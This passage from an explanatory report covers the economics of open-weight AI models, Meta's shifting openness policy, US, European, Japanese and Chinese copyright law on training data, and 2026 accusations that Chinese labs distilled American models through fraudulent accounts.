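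But most companies will not run their own machines. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open models faster than they learn to host them. Companies that rent hosting for an open model can change hosts and keep the model, which customers of a closed lab usually cannot do. Hospitals, banks and public bodies that need someone to be legally responsible for the service have fewer hosts to choose from, because a downloaded model comes with no such guarantee.

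### Why a company gives away a costly model

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as they do cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company that sells one therefore has a reason to make the other cheap or even free.

Nvidia develops a family of open models called Nemotron. The Axios article *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes this as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for Nvidia's chips and software. Whether Nvidia gains depends on why models get cheaper. If hosts accept lower profits, each token still needs as much computing as before, and Nvidia gains from every extra token. If a model needs fewer chips to do the same work, Nvidia could lose. Investors feared the second case in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and reported unusually low training costs. Nvidia's shares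 fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. They fell 4.6% around the release of the more expensive Kimi K3, though Taboga warns that other news moved the markets in both periods.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026. Taboga takes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper. Demirer and colleagues are more doubtful. They estimate that when a host cuts its price by 10%, it sells only slightly more than 10% more tokens in the short run, and some of that increase comes from customers switching from other hosts. Most of the growth in demand probably comes from new uses of AI, and cheap models are only one cause of those.

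Microsoft can earn money on its Azure cloud from an open model that somebody else paid to train. It did something similar with Linux, the free operating system, which it began offering on Azure and selling services around after years of hostility. But Microsoft is also one of the few companies allowed to sell OpenAI's closed models, so it also profits when those models stay closed.

### Meta's changes of course

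Meta launched its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that it served Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. And after years of building phone apps under Apple's rules, he did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed platform.

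A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, Bellan (2025) read this as a change of policy. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its expensively rebuilt AI division, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the release a pivot from the open strategy. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

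On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg defended open AI in a 6,500-word essay. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it had on the market, within weeks. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had still not released the open weights when it launched version 1.3 on 2 September, as van Weelie noted in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

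The commercial argument of 2024 has weakened because Meta now sells access to its models. It sells cheaply, and Zuckerberg has attacked other labs for their "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise AI from its advertising business and Anthropic cannot. Meta may have good reasons for these decisions, but a startup that built on Llama in 2024 because it expected a steady supply of better versions would have chosen badly.

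### Whether open release pays for itself

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) built an economic model of how developers choose how open to be and fitted it to data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who release weights must therefore expect later benefits, such as more programmers building on their models.

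Nvidia and Meta can wait because they have other income, but a company that mainly makes models is more exposed. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) fell 35% and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. These price movements cover only two days of busy news, but they fit Taboga's view that open models move profits to other parts of the industry instead of destroying them. A firm with only a model to sell can lose its market to the next free one, while firms with an established customer base, data centres or popular applications keep earning.

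Moonshot's licence for K3 is an attempt to solve this problem. The agreement that larger hosts must sign lets Moonshot ask for a share of their income, whereas hosts of GLM-5.2 owe Z.ai nothing. Moonshot has good reason to want other hosts, because it ran short of computing capacity within days of K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions.

Charging hosts a fee helps developers afford open release, but it weakens the economic case for openness. Open models lower prices because anyone can run them without paying the developer. If every host owes a fee, that fee sets a minimum price, and a developer that can refuse to license a host can decide who competes. If the fees were high enough to fund the next frontier model, customers would have something close to a closed model, except that they could keep it on their own machines.

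### Who controls AI

Concern about who controls AI doesn't depend on whether open models save money. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it and for what purpose, and can change it for every user overnight. If models are closed, a government that wants to control what people do with AI needs to pressure only a few companies. In his August essay, quoted in The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), Zuckerberg rejected the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". He added that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has historically gone badly.

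Some researchers who worry about the dangers of open release take this seriously. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues count decentralised control among the main benefits of openness, although they conclude that some future models may be too dangerous to release. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger and other colleagues distinguish four meanings of spreading power over AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits and sharing decisions about it. Publishing weights widens use a lot and development somewhat. It does little to share decisions, since the developer alone chooses whether to publish, even though the choice affects thousands of other people.

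The usual reply, made by David Gray Widder and his co-authors, is that power stays concentrated even when models are open, because computing power does. An organisation that can run a million copies of a model is more powerful than one that can run only a hundred. This difference matters more as AI does more work without people, because having more chips then amounts to having a larger workforce.

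This reply refutes the claim that open weights make everyone equal, but open weights still protect their holders from being cut off. A newspaper or an opposition party that runs a capable model on rented machines can keep using it after the developer changes its terms, and doesn't need millions of copies to do so. The protection lasts only while open models stay reasonably close to the best closed ones. Nagle and Yue found that, on a hard science test, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed score in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025. If that gap widened again, or if Moonshot and its peers stopped releasing weights, the weights already in circulation would protect people less each year.

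Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when governments could also limit the power of AI companies by requiring independent audits, imposing liability or funding public research. These measures would restrain the owners of closed models and, unlike open weights, could also restrain the owners of large data centres. But they depend on a competent and well-meaning government, so someone who fears the government as much as the companies will still want a copy of the weights.

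### Regulatory capture and self-interest

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A safety rule can impose costs that small rivals cannot bear, and it may also require something that only one kind of business can do. For example, a developer that has published its model's weights can no longer monitor or ban users, so requiring developers to control later uses amounts to banning them from publishing weights.

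a16z makes this complaint about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024 that never became law. The big labs did not behave as a simple theory of capture predicts, though. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Meta and Google, while Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support. A clearer case of companies seeking protection is the lobbying for government help against large-scale distillation, which Ars Technica, in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Limits on distillation would directly protect what they sell.

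Supporters of open models also want help from the government. a16z asks public agencies to consider open tools when they buy software, and wants public money for open development and affordable computing power for startups. These policies would help the kind of companies it invests in. Axios's *The call for U.S. open sourced players* quotes Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark, who wrote that "nearly everyone in the AI economy" except Anthropic and OpenAI has a reason to prefer open models. He meant this as a criticism of the two labs, but it also means that nearly everyone on his side stands to gain from open models.

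The motives behind an argument don't determine whether it is sound, as the price studies show. Nagle's own summary, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), identifies him as advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source. a16z and Menlo Ventures have both invested in OpenRouter. But Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft and Amazon, found much the same price gap, so these ties are not enough reason to dismiss the whole study. The $25 billion claim is weak because of how Nagle and Yue calculated it and how a16z worded it, which readers can see without knowing who invested in what.

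A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders cannot check what the speaker says. If a closed lab says that its private tests show a model is too dangerous to publish, or Meta says that it will publish a model within weeks, the public has to judge the statement partly by the speaker's record and what the speaker stands to gain. Outside testers with access to the model could check the lab's claim, and a dated commitment would make Meta's promise easier to enforce.

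## The claimed right to train on public data

Every developer, open or closed, trains on text that other people wrote, and nearly all claim the right to do so without asking. They argue that a machine may learn from anything that people may read on the open web. EFF, the digital-rights group that Barlow co-founded, treats this as a matter of free expression and argues that restrictive rights holders should not endanger learning "by anyone". Andreessen Horowitz made the commercial case to the US Copyright Office in 2023, warning that copyright liability would "kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models.

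Training differs from reading because a computer has to copy a novel before it can train on it, while a person can read a library's copy without making another. Copyright is mainly a right to control copying, so in the United States the claimed right to train on public data depends on fair use.

### Access, copying and contract

Developers gather text by scraping the web with a crawler, a program that requests a page as a browser would, saves it and follows its links to other pages. Many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. They strip out menus and advertisements, discard duplicates and split the remaining text into tokens for training. They therefore copy the pages when they store them and again when they feed them to the model. In a court brief that appears in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the US Justice Department divides the process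 into acquisition, training and output, and notes that each stage may raise its own copyright questions.

A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that particular crawlers should leave alone. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to stay away. But the file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it still gets the page. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, compared it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that ignoring it was like breaking a digital lock. The website's owner also controls the file, so a novelist whose book turns up on a pirate site can't use it to block crawlers there. And a newspaper that blocks a crawler can't take back the articles the crawler has already collected.

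Computer-crime law mostly determines whether a scraper may visit a page at all. hiQ Labs, a company that predicted which employees were likely to quit, scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California held, at a preliminary stage, that this probably wasn't hacking, because anyone could see the profiles without a password. But later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

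In 2024 another California judge held that copyright law overrode the terms of service of the social network X, because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. Text that anyone can view online can still be protected by copyright, and none of these rulings decided whether a developer may copy protected work for training.

### The four factors applied to a novel

Suppose a developer copies a thriller published last year and trains a general-purpose chatbot on it, along with millions of other texts. A US court would weigh four factors, which the Copyright Act lists without specifying how much each one counts.

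The court would first ask why the developer copied the book. It helps the developer if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original and does not simply replace it. The developer has a strong argument here, because it wants the thriller for patterns in its language, while readers want it for the story. The novelist can reply that the developer is a business and that some people use chatbots to write thrillers.

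The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the novelist because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing, but this factor rarely decides a case.

The third factor is how much of the work the developer copied. Here it copied the whole book, which normally counts against fair use. But in 2015 an appeals court let Google scan entire books for a search engine that showed only snippets, because the search needed the full text and the public never received it. A developer can make the same argument about training if its chatbot does not recite long passages.

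The fourth factor is harm to the market for the book, and most of the dispute is about what counts as harm. If the chatbot recites chapters on request, some people will read those instead of buying the book, and courts readily count that. The novelist has also lost the licence fee the developer might have paid. Many judges ignore this loss because counting it would be circular. Everyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee, so no use would ever be fair. The chatbot may also help other people publish many cheap thrillers that copy nothing from this one but compete with it for readers. Lawyers call this market dilution, and judges disagree about whether it counts.

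### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries by its editors of the legal points in each opinion. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in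 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only text from public court opinions. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains why this argument failed. The judges looked at the purpose of the finished product, which was to help lawyers find the law. Westlaw uses headnotes for the same purpose, so they found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the judges replied that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case either, since it had taken more than it needed in order to build a substitute for Westlaw.

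Ross's system found passages but did not generate text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges went out of their way to stress this, though lawyers expect other courts to test how far the reasoning reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance takes the other side in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The law professor Matthew Sag had complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that the trial judge never properly explained why generative AI should be different.

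The decision doesn't bind judges in New York or California, where rights holders have brought most of the large cases. Its reasoning would be dangerous for a company that trained on a newspaper's archive to sell a rival news service. It is less of a threat to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot does many things that no novel or newspaper does.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

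Two California judges had ruled on training chatbots with books in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased copies, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anyone could have downloaded those files, so his ruling counts against the idea that whatever is publicly available is free to use.

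Anthropic faced damages of $750 to $150,000 for each pirated book if a jury found that it had infringed wilfully. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, and had filed claims for 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected complaints that the sum was too small, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) notes. No payment was due for most of the seven million files, because many were duplicates and a book qualified only if its owner had registered the copyright in time. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

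In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over pirated books that Meta had used to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought it would usually be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had compared that worry to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates too many writers. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time.

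Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had barely argued market dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. His decision affects only those thirteen people. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) blames their defeat on "poor lawyering" and notes that nobody brought an immediate appeal on fair use. As of July 2026, the court still had a trial scheduled on other issues, including the allegation that Meta passed pirated files to others while downloading them.

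Supporters of free training can fairly claim that both judges accepted their main argument about purpose. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who has since filed a brief on OpenAI's side, told a Senate committee that the judges were right. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a developing judicial consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, and sharp disagreement on other issues. The firm represents OpenAI, but the two opinions support its description. The opinions don't establish a general right to train on public data, since one judge penalised a company for how it got its books and the other thought most training on protected works would not qualify as fair use because of market harm.

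### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Stein now hears its case together with those of other publishers and authors. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Statutory minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November.

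In Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting to copy entire articles freely. OpenAI replied publicly on 30 October with excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. Its supporters included librarians, law professors, the US government and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. OpenAI did not mention any briefs filed for the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side.

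Wikimedia argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. When a chatbot looks up this morning's article and retells it, readers may have no reason to visit the newspaper's site. That can happen even if the model never trained on the article, so publishers could still sue over answers even if courts ruled that training is lawful.

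Book publishers have meanwhile filed new suits against Meta and Google. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that market dilution is central to both. The publishers therefore have a chance to supply the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.

### Disagreement inside the US government

The US Copyright Office published an advance version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Non-commercial research would often qualify, but the Office wrote that a company goes beyond fair use when it copies vast numbers of works to make content that competes with them, especially if it obtained them illegally. The Office was sceptical of the comparison with human learning, because people remember books imperfectly, while a computer makes exact copies and a model can write at superhuman speed.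 It recognised market dilution as a harm but called this "uncharted territory". It recommended that the government let voluntary licensing develop before intervening. President Trump moved to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after publication. She sued, and the dispute over her job was unresolved in September 2026.

That month the Justice Department took the opposite view in the Times case. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the filing appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, had asked the administration for help in such cases almost a year earlier.

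The department calls Chhabria's theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). It argues that outputs are a separate use, so they have no bearing on whether training was fair. It also argues that copyright does not recognise harm from a new work that shares a genre with the original but is not substantially similar to it. Lee goes further in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* and calls the Copyright Office's version of the theory unconstitutional.

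The argument about genre is stronger than the attempt to separate training from outputs. Copyright has never protected a thriller writer from other thrillers, however many appear. Separating training from outputs is harder to defend because developers copy books only to make models that produce something. Four weeks after the department filed its brief, the Third Circuit judged Ross's training by the purpose of the product.

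Stein doesn't have to follow the department. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the department's filing also surprised the Copyright Office and the patent office. It may therefore not reflect the considered view of the agencies that know the subject best.

### Opting out in Europe and free training in Japan

European law gives developers a right that American developers have to argue for in court. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it to mine it for patterns, even for profit, unless the owner has reserved that right. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine protected works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects.

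The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are not exempt from either duty. Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. In *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, Constantin (2026) contrasts this recital with the American position. Because a recital explains a law but cannot create a duty by itself, it is uncertain how far the EU can enforce its opt-out against training done in the United States.

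Japanese law comes closer to what the investors want. Since 2019 Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings they express. Companies may rely on this exception, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. But it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example if a developer copies a database that its owner sells for analysis. Japan's cultural agency has also advised that the exception does not cover training intended to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

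### Would payment hand the lead to China?

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google raised copyright in their advice to the White House on an AI action plan. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also said its models learn patterns from works and are trained not to replicate them for the public, TechSpot reported. Google argued more mildly for exceptions that allow training on publicly available material, and complained that negotiations with data owners are long and unpredictable. In its brief, the Justice Department repeats the rivalry argument but takes "no position" on whether a licensing system would be workable. Vivek Shah, who runs Ziff Davis, has called that combination muddled.

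Licensing would slow training a great deal if developers needed individual permission for everything. Millions of people own the text of the open web, many of them anonymous, and nobody could negotiate with them all. An organised system can, however, find most owners of registered books. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers came forward for 91% of the eligible titles in less than a year. But those books are a small part of the training data. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, the 482,000 books in the settlement contain some 63 billion, less than 1% of the nine trillion in Olmo 3's pool of text.

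Licensing works from organised owners, such as publishers, would be expensive but would not drive the leading American labs out of business. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors half of a $5,000 fee for a three-year AI licence on each title. At $5,000 a title, licensing all the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's with Google about $60 million a year. Some of this money also buys things that fair use does not provide, such as access to new articles behind a paywall.

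Chinese developers may also be less free to train on public data than the argument assumes. China's copyright law has no general exception for text and data mining, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for producing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). A Hangzhou court reached a similar result against a platform where users shared a model fine-tuned on Ultraman, though it favoured treating training data leniently and outputs more strictly.

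Chinese developers probably face much less legal risk in practice than American ones, even though China's written rules are not obviously looser. Their advantage shrinks if they want American customers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists suits in California against two Chinese companies, MiniMax and ByteDance. Collecting damages from a foreign developer may be difficult, but this is true in other industries too, and Congress has not usually responded by excusing American firms from copyright.

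The evidence supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Requiring permission for every web page could seriously hurt American developers. Making them pay for books or avoid pirate sites would raise their costs, but nobody has shown that it would decide which country leads. The general argument that any delay helps China raises questions that don't depend on copyright.

### Consent, pay and lost markets

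Some writers object to training even if they are paid. They don't want a machine to imitate them, and they resent having to opt out of something they never agreed to. Defenders of training answer that copyright has never given authors complete control. A critic can quote a novel without permission, and a parodist can mock it. That is a good answer to the claim that consent is always necessary, but it is less convincing as a defence of ignoring robots.txt, since a developer that respected the file would lose only the pages whose owners had objected.

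Those who demand payment argue that the models would be far worse without the works. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria wrote that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. It is harder to decide how much they should pay. A novel of 130,000 tokens makes up about one part in 70 million of a nine-trillion-token collection. If a developer shared out $1 billion by length, the novelist would get roughly $14. Publishers negotiate much more than that because a professionally edited book is worth more than an average web page, and because a developer with a licence need not fear a lawsuit. So the $5,000 fee doesn't show what every writer on the web could expect.

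Rights holders have better evidence of lost markets when a chatbot or search engine answers questions from their pages. The Pew Research Center tracked American adults' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it did not. Searches that produce summaries may involve different kinds of questions, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. The finding still fits Wikimedia's view that retrieval threatens publishers more directly than training does. Competition from AI-written books could plausibly harm the market for novels, but that harm remains largely unmeasured.

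The Justice Department replies that AI also helps small publishers compete, for instance by letting them illustrate articles without hiring a photographer, though this does not help photographers. Rights holders also point out that some AI companies that defend training on public data object when rivals train on their models' outputs.

### The burden on small and open developers

Supporters of free training argue that licensing would entrench the largest companies. The Justice Department warns that only the richest firms could pay, which would create an "oligopoly on LLM training" (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind chatbots). Prices support this concern. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, which would buy licences for only 550 books at HarperCollins's rate.

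Developers could instead pay through a collective licence, with fees based on revenue rather than a flat amount per book. Radio stations often pay collecting societies for music this way. A similar scheme could charge a university little or nothing, and would remove much of the disadvantage for small developers. The Trump administration has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, but has left open when developers would need a licence. The scheme would be harder to design for open models, because a developer that gives away its weights may have no revenue to share, while the hosts that run the model do.

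Open developers can also avoid the problem by training on public-domain and openly licensed text. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released eight terabytes of such text as the Common Pile. They used it to train models with seven billion weights, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, then two years old. Developers evidently don't need to copy copyrighted text without permission to build useful models, but the result doesn't show that they could build a frontier model this way.

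Publishing the training data creates a separate risk, because it gives rights holders a list of what to sue over. Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a public collection of pirated books, among its sources, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* used that disclosure in their complaint. Authors have brought similar suits against Nvidia and Databricks over models trained on public datasets that included Books3. In Germany, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had published a catalogue of links to images. LAION won, but had to defend itself in court. Islam and Zaman found that Meta's later reports disclosed less about its data. They do not establish why, but legal caution is a likely reason.

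Keeping training data secret protects a developer only partly, since a court can order it to reveal its sources. But an outsider needs some reason to suspect infringement before suing, and a fully open developer provides one by disclosing its sources. The law therefore discourages the disclosure that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mandatory summaries of training data, like those in Europe, reduce open developers' disadvantage by making closed developers reveal something too.

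The weights may also be a legal risk. In November 2025 a London court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy under British law, because its weights did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, anyone who publishes weights that contain lyrics could be distributing copies of the songs. A closed lab can filter the lyrics out of its chatbot's answers, but an open developer cannot add a filter to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

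## Distillation, or training on another company's model

A developer can also get training text by sending another company's model thousands or millions of questions and keeping the answers, a practice called distillation. The signatories of the July letter defend it as an ordinary technique. US officials call it theft when Chinese companies do it to American models.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. A developer picks a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and prepares thousands of problems that require it. The developer sends these to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest until it tends to give similar ones.

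Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation for an article AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

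This kind of training is cheap because the dataset is tiny. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the whole set would contain about 54 million, while Alibaba trained the original model on some 18 trillion. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so one pass through the examples would take about 1/300,000 of the computing used in the original training. The teacher's developer has already paid for the research and computing that made the answers good.

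The student also learns more from each example than it would from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a weak model can fail a hard problem a hundred times and learn little, because the only feedback is that each attempt was wrong. A worked solution gives it the right next step at every point. But distillation passes on only the skills that the examples demonstrate, and somebody must already have trained a capable student.

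In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers.

### The accusations of 2026

American complaints about Chinese distillation go back at least to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek that year extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

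Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once. Most requests were about coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the records.

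In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that after Kimi K3 came out in July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and using a sophisticated system to get around access restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones and that officials would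 look into them. Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

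Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train V3 and R1. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but their dates would still be wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI gives that model away under the Apache licence, so Moonshot could train on its answers without an account or OpenAI's permission.

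The evidence of the Chinese government's role is even weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer that the government knew about the campaigns but present no direct evidence that it directed them.

### China's replies

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said the July accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. But a distiller can start using a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

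China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It accused Washington of double standards, since American companies distil Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The comparison is weak where the Chinese models are open. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The ministry argues that American companies abuse their market position to impose unfair terms, such as bans on whole regions.

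Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had rebutted the specific allegations. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitment.

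### How much of China's progress it explains

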